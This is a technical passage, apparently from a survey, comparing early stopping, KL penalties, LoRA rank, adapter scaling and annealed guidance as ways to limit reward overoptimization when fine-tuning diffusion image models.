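Whether that helps depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Suppose a real improvement has a curvature of 1 and an exploitable error has a curvature of 0.1. At $\tau = 2$, the run has gone 86% of the way to the improvement and 18% of the way to the error. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would allow 67% and 17%. If the curvatures are swapped, so are the percentages, because both formulas depend on a direction's curvature and not on whether it is an improvement or an error.

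### Where the analogy fails

Early stopping and the KL penalty can give exactly the same distribution in one simple case, where the base model is again a standard normal and the reward is $r(x) = x$. The reward's slope is 1 everywhere, so gradient flow moves the mean to $\tau$ and leaves the variance at 1. The tilted optimum has a mean of $1/\lambda$ and a variance of 1, so the two distributions match when training stops at $\tau = 1/\lambda$.

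Early stopping and the penalty no longer give the same result when the reward has a peak. With $r(x) = -(x-2)^2/2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the tilted optimum has mean 4/3 and variance 1/3. Suppose the model turns noise $z$ into a sample $x = m + sz$, and gradient flow trains $m$ and $s$ from $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. The mean reaches 4/3 at $\tau = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, when $s = e^{-\tau} = 1/3$. The stopped run therefore has the same mean as the penalized one, but its variance is 1/9, a third as large.

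Training $\log s$ instead of $s$, though, gives a variance of 0.31 at the same moment, close to the penalized value. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective is the same distribution under any parameterization, but the result of a stopped run also depends on which parameters the optimizer adjusts. A diffusion model has millions of parameters, so nothing guarantees that a stopped run trades variety for reward at the rate a KL penalty would.

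Real rewards are also not quadratic. A learned reward may have no maximum near the base model, so drift grows with training time. Exploits can also appear suddenly, as when a model trained with DDPO began writing the number of animals into the picture. The formula for a quadratic reward cannot describe this, because in it every gap closes smoothly from the first step.

The effect of early stopping also depends on the optimizer. Most of these experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as far per update as one with a large gradient. In the extreme case, every weight moves by the learning rate $\eta$ at each update until it reaches its target. After $n$ updates, weight $i$ has covered a fraction $\min(1,\, n\eta/|\theta^*_i - \theta_{0,i}|)$ of the distance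 from its starting value $\theta_{0,i}$ to its target $\theta^*_i$, regardless of the curvature. Stopping early still limits how far the weights can move, but it no longer favours steep directions over flat ones.

For the same reason, a number of steps is hard to interpret without the learning rate. Black and colleagues trained all the denoiser's weights at a learning rate of 0.00001, but needed 0.0003 to get comparable performance from a LoRA adapter. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports DDPO runs at two settings, both with 256 images per epoch. One made 2 updates per epoch at a learning rate of 0.0003, and the other made 100 at 0.0001. Each Adam update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the second run could move its weights up to 17 times as far per epoch, and stopping after 50 epochs would allow very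 different amounts of change in the two runs.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The simplest way to decide when to stop is to look at the images. Black and colleagues, who used no KL term, took each method's sample images from the last checkpoint before its images began to deteriorate. They picked that checkpoint by hand because, in 2023, they knew of no general-purpose way to prevent overoptimization. A person can notice faults that no score measures, but different people may pick different checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues object that the approach doesn't scale because someone has to watch every run. Published samples chosen this way also give too favorable an impression, because the people choosing the checkpoint have already seen what comes after it. Anyone who looks at only one image per prompt will also miss a diversity collapse.

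In ordinary supervised learning, training stops when the error on a validation set, examples kept out of training, begins to rise. In reward fine-tuning, scoring images from held-out prompts with the same reward model can show whether the model has merely memorized its training prompts, but not whether it is exploiting the reward model. Black and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor with the names of 45 common animals as prompts, then measured the reward on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. The score rose on the unseen animals and, to a lesser degree, on the objects, so the model had not just memorized its prompts. But an exploit can carry over to new prompts as easily as an improvement can, especially when the reward model doesn't take the prompt as input, so the validation score may keep rising long after the images have gone bad.

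A validation set of images is more useful because it adds information that the reward model does not supply. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) deals with models distilled to generate an image in one or two steps. Its method, LaSRO, trains a second network to imitate the reward model in latent space, which provides gradients even when the original reward has no usable ones. The paper plots ImageReward over the course of training for LaSRO and several rivals, and summarizes each curve by the checkpoint with the best FID against the images of MJHQ-30K, a reference set balanced over ten common categories. Each method is therefore judged only by the reward it had when its images were closest to the reference set.

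At those checkpoints, LaSRO had raised the two-step model's ImageReward from 0.781 to 0.998. A variant of DDPO reached 0.830 and a variant of Diffusion-DPO reached 0.821. These figures do not isolate the effect of stopping early. All the methods also trained on the original distillation loss, which keeps them close to the starting model, and Jia and colleagues had already tuned each method against overoptimization by looking at samples. The stopping rule is also biased because FID measures resemblance to one set of images, so the rule would stop a model too soon if the model was improving in some other style.

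A held-out reward is a more common choice. The DDPO run whose LAION score fell on "four wolves in the park" used one LoRA adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for all four prompts. The score fell within 25,000 reward queries, or about 98 rounds of 256 images and 390 updates. Black and colleagues single out only this prompt. They call the overoptimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and their samples at 20,000 queries still look good. A stopping rule based on the average score over all four prompts might have missed the drop. The drop is also hard to interpret, because the LAION predictor does not measure whether an image has the number of wolves the prompt asked for, and a picture with the right number may be less attractive than a portrait of one wolf.

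At 20,000 queries, the same run scored higher than the published DPOK results on all four prompts, even though DPOK uses a KL penalty. This is decent evidence that a short run doesn't need one. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt and the two methods used different settings.

Zhang and colleagues made the held-out test more systematic by plotting a held-out reward against the training reward instead of against time. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 through LoRA adapters and plotted ImageReward against the LAION score, PickScore against HPSv2, and HPSv2 against PickScore. A curve that flattens or turns down indicates overoptimization, and runs can be compared at the same training reward even if their learning rates or step counts differ. DDPO with 100 updates per epoch gained training reward faster than DDPO with 2,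 but its held-out scores were worse at the same training reward. The learning rates also differed, so the number of updates may not be the only cause.

A chosen reward may be an unreliable stopping point, because methods that reach the same reward can differ in how much variety their images keep. Zhang and colleagues compared images from several methods at a LAION score of about 7, using the same random seed. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish", and AlignProp's images all had the same painting style. Zhang and colleagues' own method, TDPO, kept more variety. It trains a small extra network, called a critic, to estimate a separate reward for each denoising step, whereas DDPO uses one score for the whole chain.

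Zhang and colleagues also found that resetting the critic's dormant neurons, which never activate, to random values during training made overoptimization worse. Resetting only the active neurons every ten epochs made it milder. They interpret this as primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to the earliest training experience, which they locate in the active neurons. If they are right, some of the damage starts early in training, and stopping can limit it but not undo it. This explanation is tentative, because the resets clearly changed the outcome but don't establish what the neurons had stored.

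A held-out reward is also no longer held out once it has been used to choose a checkpoint. The best of 50 noisy scores is partly luck, so reporting it as the result overstates the model's performance. In experiments on GenEval and text rendering, *GRPO-Guard* (CVPR 2026) tracks image quality during training with PickScore, but uses a "gold score" combining HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward for the final evaluation. The two measures are not fully independent, because PickScore and HPSv2 are derived from the same network.

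The remaining rule is to set a KL budget and stop when the measured drift reaches it. Unlike a step count, a KL budget means the same thing at any learning rate. Measuring KL for a diffusion model requires running the base model on the same noisy images, as the KL penalty does, but only at occasional checkpoints and without computing gradients. Someone still has to choose the budget, and an average over prompts can hide one that has drifted much further than the rest. Stopping at a given KL also doesn't guarantee the highest reward possible at that KL, because only the tilted distribution is certain to achieve it.

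### Whether a KL penalty only delays the damage

If early stopping and a KL penalty produce the same models, the penalty is unnecessary. This idea comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model against the imitations. Changing the KL penalty affected how early the gold score levelled off, but not the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. Black and colleagues cite this result as their reason for choosing checkpoints by hand.

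Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) make a similar claim about image models in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a policy-gradient method whose critic is a converted diffusion model. In their experience, a KL penalty slows the growth of the reward, but runs with and without the penalty show similar reward hacking once they reach the same reward. With human-preference rewards, the images settle into recurring styles and colours. With GenEval, the images contain the requested objects, but the backgrounds are simplified or missing.

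Liu and colleagues claim the opposite in their 2025 paper on Flow-GRPO, saying that with a suitable weight, a penalized run reaches the same reward as an unpenalized one and keeps its image quality, though it needs longer training. Zhu and colleagues' table fits this claim. The penalized and unpenalized versions both score 0.95 on GenEval, but the penalized one has better held-out scores. If the penalty only caused delay, two models with the same GenEval score should be equally damaged.

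That comparison uses the unpenalized run's final checkpoint, which may come well after the run first reached a GenEval score of 0.95. GenEval cannot exceed 1, so a run at 0.95 has little reward left to gain, but its weights can keep changing. An earlier checkpoint might therefore have had the same reward and much better images. To refute the equivalence, one would have to compare the penalized model with the first unpenalized checkpoint that reached 0.95.

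Even so, there is good reason to expect the KL penalty to work better than early stopping with a reward of this kind. Many different image distributions can get a near-perfect GenEval score, just as every distribution inside the strip got the full reward in the Swiss roll experiment. Among distributions with equal reward, the KL penalty is lowest for the one closest to the base model, while early stopping gives whichever one training reached first.

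The quadratic example helps to explain how both sides could be reporting what they saw. A run that has a squared penalty and also stops at time $\tau$ closes the fraction

$$\frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(h_i+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

For small $\tau$ this is about $h_i\tau$, the same as without a penalty, because $\lambda$ cancels. Runs with and without the penalty differ noticeably only when $\lambda\tau$ is no longer small, so a weak penalty can seem to have no effect for a long time. A strong penalty changes the endpoint as well as the speed, because the run settles where reward and penalty balance, before reaching the rewards where the worst hacking occurs.

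So the weight matters a great deal, and Liang and colleagues do not report theirs. They also compare the runs by how the images look, and give no scores or figure for the penalized runs. The evidence for Flow-GRPO is held-out scores, which can show differences that are hard to see but can also have the same errors as the training reward.

The starting models differ too. Liang and colleagues train and sample without classifier-free guidance, and their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts at 0.20 on GenEval, while He and colleagues list the same model at 0.63. Guidance probably accounts for most of the difference. If the penalty in Liang and colleagues' runs also used the unguided model as its reference, it pulled towards much weaker images and would be unlikely to preserve much quality.

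Other results on diffusion models are inconclusive. He and colleagues' penalized run kept its image quality but ended at a lower GenEval score than the unpenalized run, so their final results don't compare the two at equal reward. Zhang and colleagues plotted a penalized version of TDPO against the training reward, which is the right kind of test. They conclude that resetting active neurons worked better than the penalty, but they tried only one penalized variant and don't state the penalty's weight.

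Their DDPO runs do count against the broadest version of the equivalence, in which damage depends only on how much reward a model has gained. Changing the training settings altered the held-out score at equal training reward, so a KL penalty might also be able to. For bounded rewards like GenEval, the Flow-GRPO result is better documented than Liang and colleagues' observation, despite the doubt about which checkpoint to compare. The case that a KL penalty only delays the damage is stronger for preference scores that can keep rising as the images get worse, though the measurements supporting it come from language models.

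Liang and colleagues train on several rewards at once, with a separate critic output for each, rather than relying on early stopping alone. Adding a human-preference reward to GenEval brought back richer backgrounds and delayed reward hacking. With CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1 as additional rewards, the GenEval score reached 0.92 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. Long enough runs ended in reward hacking anyway, so Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping as a safeguard.

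### Useful learning that comes late

*GRPO-Guard* raises the separate objection that early stopping can end training while the model still has useful things to learn. In the quadratic example, this happens whenever an improvement lies in a flatter direction than the first serious exploit, because any checkpoint that has learned the improvement has also learned the exploit.

DDPO provides a plausible example of how stopping early to avoid a side effect could also prevent an improvement. Black and colleagues trained on prompts that combined an animal with an activity, and the base model never succeeded at some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Trained alone, such a prompt would be unlikely to improve, since no image would earn a useful reward. It improved because the model learned from easier prompts first. During the same run, nearly all the images became more like cartoons, though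 nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suspect that cartoons are common for such scenes in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognizes them more easily. A developer who stopped at the first sign of the cartoon style might also have missed the improvement on the dolphin prompt.

Early stopping also uses the same checkpoint for every prompt. When the held-out score began to fall for the four-wolves prompt, the other three prompts may still have been improving. Stopping there gives up any further gains on those three, while training longer makes the wolf images worse. A KL penalty with one weight for all prompts has a similar problem, but each prompt can still reach its own balance between reward and drift.

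*GRPO-Guard* repairs the clipping that GRPO already uses as a safeguard. GRPO generates a batch of images, then updates the model several times on that batch. For each denoising step, it tracks the importance ratio, which is the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch. Once the ratio for a good image exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, clipping removes the gradient so that one batch cannot push the model too far. *GRPO-Guard* reports that in Flow-GRPO, a bias in the ratio meant that no samples were clipped above $1 + \epsilon$ at any denoising step. The method corrects the bias, after which clipping occurs about equally often at the upper and lower limits.

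Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on GenEval prompts and on text rendering, and clearly favoured *GRPO-Guard* over the baselines for image quality and overall quality. But the baselines had overoptimized severely, so the result does not show how *GRPO-Guard* would compare with an earlier checkpoint of the same baseline run. On text rendering, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 to Flow-GRPO made training much less efficient. Even with the same penalty, *GRPO-Guard* learned faster than the penalized Flow-GRPO and had a higher gold score.

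Clipping measures change from the model that generated the latest batch, not from the base model. It slows drift but doesn't limit the total, so a long enough run can still drift too far. It may allow a longer stretch of useful training before someone has to choose a checkpoint.

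## Low-rank adapters and scaling them down after training

Many of the runs described so far trained a LoRA adapter instead of the denoiser's own weights. Developers use adapters mainly to save memory, but an adapter can also limit drift from the base model. Its low rank restricts which changes training can make, though this does little on its own. Scaling the adapter down after training helps more. Because the base weights stay frozen, users can multiply the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 when sampling, which moves the model part of the way back to the base. However, Jena and colleagues' theory for this scaling relies on assumptions that reward fine-tuning rarely meets.

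### What a low rank rules out

Take one layer with 1,000 inputs and an adapter of rank $r = 8$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers, and $B$ turns those eight numbers into a change in the layer's output. If all eight are zero, the input passes through exactly as it did in the base model, and such inputs fill a space of at least 992 dimensions. One can also write the update as a sum,

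$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} d_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unit vectors. Each term looks for one pattern $v_i$ in the input and adds another pattern $u_i$ to the output, with strength $d_i$. The rank caps the number of terms but not their strengths, so even an adapter of rank 1 can move a weight matrix arbitrarily far.

The closest rank-8 approximation to a full fine-tuning update keeps the update's eight strongest singular components and drops the rest. Dropping them would help prevent exploits of the reward model if those exploits lay in the weak components, but oversaturated colour is a simple change that affects every image, so it could easily be among the strongest.

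A low rank would prevent diversity collapse if the generator were a single matrix. Let an image be $x = Wz$, where $z$ is a noise sample of 1,000 numbers and $W$ is invertible. Making the generator ignore its noise would require changing $W$ to 0, which takes an update of rank 1,000. An adapter of rank 8 would leave at least 992 independent directions of variation.

This guarantee does not hold for a real denoiser, which has many layers with nonlinear operations between them. Some layers normalize their input by dividing it by its overall size. If one term of an adapter adds the same large vector to every input to such a layer, the division shrinks the differences between images. A vector 100 times larger than the rest of the input shrinks them to about a hundredth of their former size. A single strong term could therefore be enough to cause collapse, though nobody has shown that fine-tuned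 models collapse in this way.

Models with low-rank adapters do collapse in practice. Clark and colleagues used rank 8 for their runs on the LAION aesthetic predictor, and the images still became nearly identical. At rank 32, their models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore lost diversity and photorealism. Jena and colleagues also used adapters in the models that collapsed, but they don't state the rank.

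### Comparisons between ranks

These cases show that a low rank isn't enough, but it might still reduce the damage. Testing this requires comparing runs that differ only in rank, and there are few such comparisons in diffusion reward training.

In *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), Eyring, Karthik and colleagues use a low-rank adapter to save memory and computation, but rely on an explicit penalty to limit drift. They freeze the image generator and train an adapted copy, $f$, to adjust the starting noise $x_T$. Training maximizes the reward minus $\tfrac12\|f(x_T)\|^2$. This penalty approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and the original Gaussian, as long as $f$ changes slowly with its input. The KL divergence between the resulting image distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the noise distributions, because both kinds of noise pass through the same generator.

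An experiment outside reward training found that a very low rank can make images less realistic. *Learning few-step posterior samplers by unfolding and distillation of diffusion models* (2025) trained adapters for a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs. Pixel accuracy hardly depended on the rank, but FID, which is higher for less realistic images, was almost twice as high at rank 2 as at rank 5.

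For language models, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA under three reward signals and equal compute. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with the three rewards, while LoRA scored 0.295 with each. The LoRA models' answers were also a half to a quarter as long, which is useful if a model has begun to pad its answers for reward. The paper attributes the identical scores to the adapter's limited capacity. The adapters may also have learned less by the end of training, in which case the benefit came from something close to early stopping.

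*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of work on language models, describes the same trade-off more generally, in that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on the target task but preserves more of the model's performance on other tasks. Full fine-tuning learns updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

Ranks are also hard to compare fairly. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that retuning the optimizer for each rank mixes the effects of rank and tuning. But keeping every setting fixed doesn't isolate the rank either, because LoRA code usually multiplies $BA$ by a constant, lora_alpha divided by $r$, throughout training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3 at rank 32 with a lora_alpha of 64, so its multiplier is 2. At rank 8 and the same lora_alpha, the multiplier would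 be 8, and each change to $A$ or $B$ would have four times the effect.

### Weight decay

The optimizer can limit the size of the adapter directly. AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight by a small fraction at each update. With LoRA, setting the adapter weights to zero recovers the base model, so weight decay pulls the adapted model back towards its pretrained weights, as Clark and colleagues note. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the model's weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

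Their weight decay of 0.1 is weaker than it sounds because AdamW normally multiplies it by the learning rate. In the short runs, the learning rate was 0.0004, so decay multiplied the entries of $A$ and $B$ by 0.99996 at each update. Over 2,000 updates, decay alone would shrink the product $BA$ by about 15%. In the 10,000-step runs, which had a lower and falling learning rate, it would shrink $BA$ by about 7%.

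Decay is weaker still against a steady reward gradient. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so decay would cancel that movement only once the weight reached 10, but a weight can move only about 0.8 in 2,000 updates. This fits Clark and colleagues' remark that weight decay slightly improved their results but wasn't critical.

There is also a mismatch between what decay shrinks and what the model uses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that for any invertible matrix $V$, the factors $BV^{-1}$ and $VA$ give the same update as $B$ and $A$. Decay acts on the factors, so its pull depends on how the optimizer happened to split the update between them. For the split with the smallest factors,

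$$\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big) = \sum_i d_i$$

so a squared penalty on the factors charges for the sum of the strengths. One term of strength 4 costs 4, while four terms of strength 2 cost 8, although both updates are the same squared distance from the base weights. (AdamW's decay only approximates such a penalty.) The pull therefore favours a few strong changes over many weak ones, and a single strong change can be an exploit.

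### Scaling the adapter at sampling time

After training, one can sample from the model with the weights

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha BA = (1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,(W_0 + BA)$$

The right-hand side shows that scaling the adapter averages the base and fine-tuned weights. Clark and colleagues liken this to the method in Wortsman and colleagues' 2022 paper *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, which averages the weights of image classifiers before and after fine-tuning to make them more reliable on unfamiliar data. The adapter scale $\alpha$ is separate from the lora_alpha setting in training, and it should multiply the product $BA$ only once. Multiplying both $B$ and $A$ by 0.75 would scale the adapter by about 0.56.

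With adapters for HPSv2 and for PickScore, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changed the images smoothly from the base model's style to the fine-tuned one. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust $\alpha$ as they now adjust guidance strength. In their largest run, which combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, they set $\alpha$ to 0.75 to reduce overfitting to the rewards. Their unscaled models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone look more overfitted, but the combined model was also trained on a different reward, so the samples don't isolate the effect of scaling.

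By a rough calculation, a modest reduction in scale lowers KL by a larger fraction than it lowers the reward gain. If the adapter's effect on the denoiser is close to linear, a scale of $\alpha$ multiplies every difference in predicted noise by $\alpha$, and the squared difference, a proxy for KL, by $\alpha^2$. The scaled model keeps a fraction $2\alpha - \alpha^2$ of the reward gain if training reached a peak and the reward is quadratic around it, or a fraction $\alpha$ if the reward was still rising linearly.

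| $\alpha$ | Share of drift | Share of gain, at a peak | Share of gain, still rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 44% | 25% |

In both cases, the last part of the reward gain adds the most drift. Scaling down the adapter avoids much of this drift by giving up some reward. A KL penalty makes the same kind of trade, but with scaling, one training run gives a model for every $\alpha$.

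The user can also choose a different $\alpha$ for each prompt, which neither early stopping nor a fixed penalty weight allows. Clark and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A user could lower $\alpha$ for that prompt and leave it high for others, although someone still has to choose the values.

Dou, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *You Only Look One Step* (2025). They trained adapters for 1,000 steps on 45 animal prompts, with a weight decay of 0.0001, which would shrink an adapter by less than a hundredth of a percent over the whole run. The models' images became less varied, especially when the reward was the aesthetic score, and scaling the adapter down restored some of the variety. The evidence is a grid of sample images, with no measure of diversity and no held-out reward, so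 it confirms that the effect is visible but doesn't show how much scaling down reduces the reward.

Scaling an adapter down after training doesn't always help. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests this on adapters that turn language models into reward models, alongside early stopping and reducing the rank from 16 to 8. A scale of 0.75 gave partial improvements in one setting, but smaller values made accuracy much worse on both the training dataset and a different one. None of the three controls matched the paper's own method. Scaling down should be less harmful for image generation, because a base diffusion model already makes good pictures, whereas a base language model is a poor reward model.

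### Mixing adapters

Clark and colleagues also trained one adapter on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then used both at once:

$$W_0 + \alpha\,B_1A_1 + \beta\,B_2A_2$$

With coefficients between 0 and 1, the two styles blended smoothly. Dou and colleagues obtained similar blends from the aesthetic score and HPSv2. The blend has to add the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, not the factors, because $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$ contains cross terms that neither run trained. Running the models separately and averaging their predictions would multiply the generation time by the number of models.

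Mixing two adapters limits drift only if their coefficients are small enough. When the coefficients add up to 1 or less, the mixed model lies between the base model and the two fine-tuned ones. When both are 1, any change the adapters share is applied twice. HPSv2 and PickScore come from the same network, so their adapters probably share many changes, including some exploits. An exploit that works on only one of the rewards weakens as its adapter's coefficient falls.

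### Scaling as the solution to a penalized problem

Jena and colleagues' Lemma 2 is an attempt to explain scaling as a form of regularization. Let $f(\theta)$ be the negative of the expected reward, so that training minimizes it, and suppose training ends at a minimum $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{base}} + \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$. Near that minimum,

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta^*) + (\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

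where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. (The proof leaves out the usual factor of one half, which makes no difference to the result.) Now add the penalty $a\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$, with $a \ge 0$, and set the gradient of the sum to zero:

$$H(\theta - \theta^*) + a\,H(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}) = 0$$

The solution is

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+a}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

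So a scale of $\alpha = 1/(1+a)$ gives the same weights as retraining with the penalty. A scale of 0.75 corresponds to $a = 1/3$, and a scale of 0.5 to $a = 1$.

The lemma calls this Tikhonov, or $L_2$, regularization, which usually means a penalty on plain squared distance. But the penalty in the proof is weighted by $H$, so it is strongest where the reward is steepest. In a direction with curvature $h_i$, a plain penalty lets the model cover a fraction $h_i/(h_i+\lambda)$ of the distance to the optimum. The lemma's penalty has a weight of $a h_i$ in place of $\lambda$, and the curvature cancels:

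| Curvature $h_i$ | Stopped at $\tau = 1$ | Plain penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | Scaled, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.500 |

Early stopping mainly limits what the model learns slowly, while scaling reduces everything equally. In the earlier example, where the improvement was steeper than the exploit, stopping early kept 86% of the improvement and 18% of the exploit. Training to the end and scaling by 0.5 would keep half of each. If the exploit is steeper, scaling does better than early stopping.

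The lemma's penalty also differs from a KL penalty. For small changes, the KL divergence from the base model is about $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the distribution of images changes, whereas $H$ measures only how much the reward changes. Suppose training has made all the backgrounds alike, and the reward model ignores backgrounds. $H$ is then zero in that direction, so the lemma's penalty doesn't count this loss of variety, but a KL penalty would count it and push the model to undo it. Scaling by 0.5 still halves the change in the weights, whether or not that change increased the reward.

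### Where the assumptions fail

The adapter has to sit at a minimum, and most runs end when their computing budget does. In the quadratic model, a run that stops at time $\tau$ and is then scaled covers this fraction of the distance:

$$\alpha\,\big(1 - e^{-h_i\tau}\big)$$

This is about $\alpha h_i\tau$ in flat directions, the same as stopping at the earlier time $\alpha\tau$, and about $\alpha$ in steep directions. Scaling a run that stopped before converging therefore combines the two controls, and the lemma describes only the steep directions. Even a converged run is at a minimum only among the changes a rank-$r$ adapter can make, and full fine-tuning could usually raise the reward further from the same point.

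The quadratic approximation also has to hold as far back as the base model, although the proof assumes only that $f$ is convex near the minimum. Clark and colleagues' smooth image transitions suggest that nothing goes badly wrong in between, but the reward curve could still be far from quadratic. One could test this by measuring the reward at several values of $\alpha$ and checking whether the gains follow $2\alpha - \alpha^2$, which they would not if an exploit appeared suddenly.

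Some training recipes try to make the assumption more plausible. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which averages the weights of base and fine-tuned reward models, first trains only the new output layer and then unfreezes part of the network. This is meant to keep the fine-tuned weights in the same loss basin as the starting weights, with no barrier between them. Averaging is safer within a single basin, but the loss there is not necessarily quadratic.

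The one-dimensional examples show that how well scaling works depends little on whether the lemma's assumptions hold. With a standard normal base model and the reward $r(x) = x$, there is no minimum, so the lemma doesn't apply. Yet if training has moved the mean to $m$ and left the variance at 1, scaling by $\alpha$ moves the mean to $\alpha m$. The resulting distribution is exactly a tilted optimum and lies on the reward–drift frontier.

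With $r(x) = -(x-2)^2/2$ and samples $x = m + sz$, the loss is quadratic everywhere, so the lemma holds exactly. Full training ends at $m = 2$ and $s = 0$, where all samples are identical. Scaling the update by 2/3 gives a mean of 4/3 and a variance of 1/9. The KL-penalized optimum with the same mean has a variance of 1/3, three times as large.

### Using the adapter only late in sampling

A single $\alpha$ applies equally to every sampling step, although early and late steps affect the sample differently. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with data that form two narrow clusters, around +1 and −1. Adding noise gradually merges the clusters, so a very noisy sample can still end up in either one, while a sample with little noise left can only end up in the nearer one.

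If the clusters are single points, the odds that a noisy value $x_t$ came from +1 are $e^{2\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2}$, where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal that remains (not the adapter scale) and $\sigma_t^2 = 1 - \alpha_t^2$. A value of 1 at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, while a value of 0.9 at $\alpha_t = 0.9$ gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. If the clusters stand for two compositions, the early steps determine which one appears and the late steps fill in detail.

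Jena and colleagues' method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), therefore follows the base model early and the fine-tuned model late. At each step it averages their noise predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, c, t) = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, c, t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

Sampling starts at $t = T$ with only the base model ($\gamma = 1$) and ends at $t = 0$ with only the fine-tuned model. The user picks $p$, which sets the weights in between. Halfway through, the fine-tuned model has a weight of 50% for $p = 1$, 25% for $p = 2$ and 3% for $p = 5$. Jena and colleagues used $p = 2$ for their sample images.

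AIG might keep diversity that uniform scaling loses because a small push has more effect in the early denoising steps. Suppose the fine-tuned model steers every noise sample towards one composition. Scaling its adapter by 0.5 halves the push at every step, but half may still be enough to steer many samples to that composition before theirs is set. A uniform $\alpha$ would have to be close to zero to avoid this, and the late steps would then lose the style that earns a high reward. AIG can use the base model while the composition is being set and still apply the full adapter at the end.

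It takes more compute to run, since most steps need a prediction from both models. To a first approximation, a single model could produce the same effect if its adapter scale rose during sampling as $1 - \gamma(t)$.

AIG is named after annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one and weights each sample to correct for incomplete adjustment to the target. AIG omits these weights, so it is not an exact version of the method. Its target at $t = 0$ is the fine-tuned model's own distribution, so if the samples fully adjusted to it, they would collapse as the fine-tuned model does. They stay varied because the late steps cannot move a sample from one composition to another.

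This works only if every composition the base model produces has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues think this is usually true of style but may not be of the number or position of objects. If the prompt specifies four wolves and the base model draws three, the late steps can improve the fur but are unlikely to add a wolf. Accordingly, they report much better image quality but no significant improvement in how well images match their prompts.

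Clark and colleagues had already tried an abrupt version of this switch to find out which steps the adapter affects. They used the base model for the first part of a 50-step chain and turned the adapter on for the rest. The images changed substantially only if the adapter was on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. When they instead turned the adapter on at first and off later, its early use mattered too. So the early steps that AIG returns to the base model contribute to both the fine-tuned look and the collapse. This is surprising because the adapters were trained with a reward gradient that passed through only the last few sampling steps.

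## Cutting the reward gradient short

The truncation length $K$ determines which sampling steps the reward gradient passes through, but the model uses the updated weights at every step. Clark and colleagues' adapters also changed steps that the gradient did not pass through. A small $K$ therefore does not limit drift by design, because training can still affect the early steps, where the composition is decided. It may limit drift in practice, but most of the published experiments measured how quickly the reward rises rather than drift.

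### What a stop-gradient removes

Write one sampling step as $x_{t-1} = \phi_t(x_t; \theta)$. The same weights $\theta$ act at each of the $T$ steps, so the gradient of the reward has one term per step:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\; J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{i-1}\; \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial \phi_t}{\partial x_t}$$

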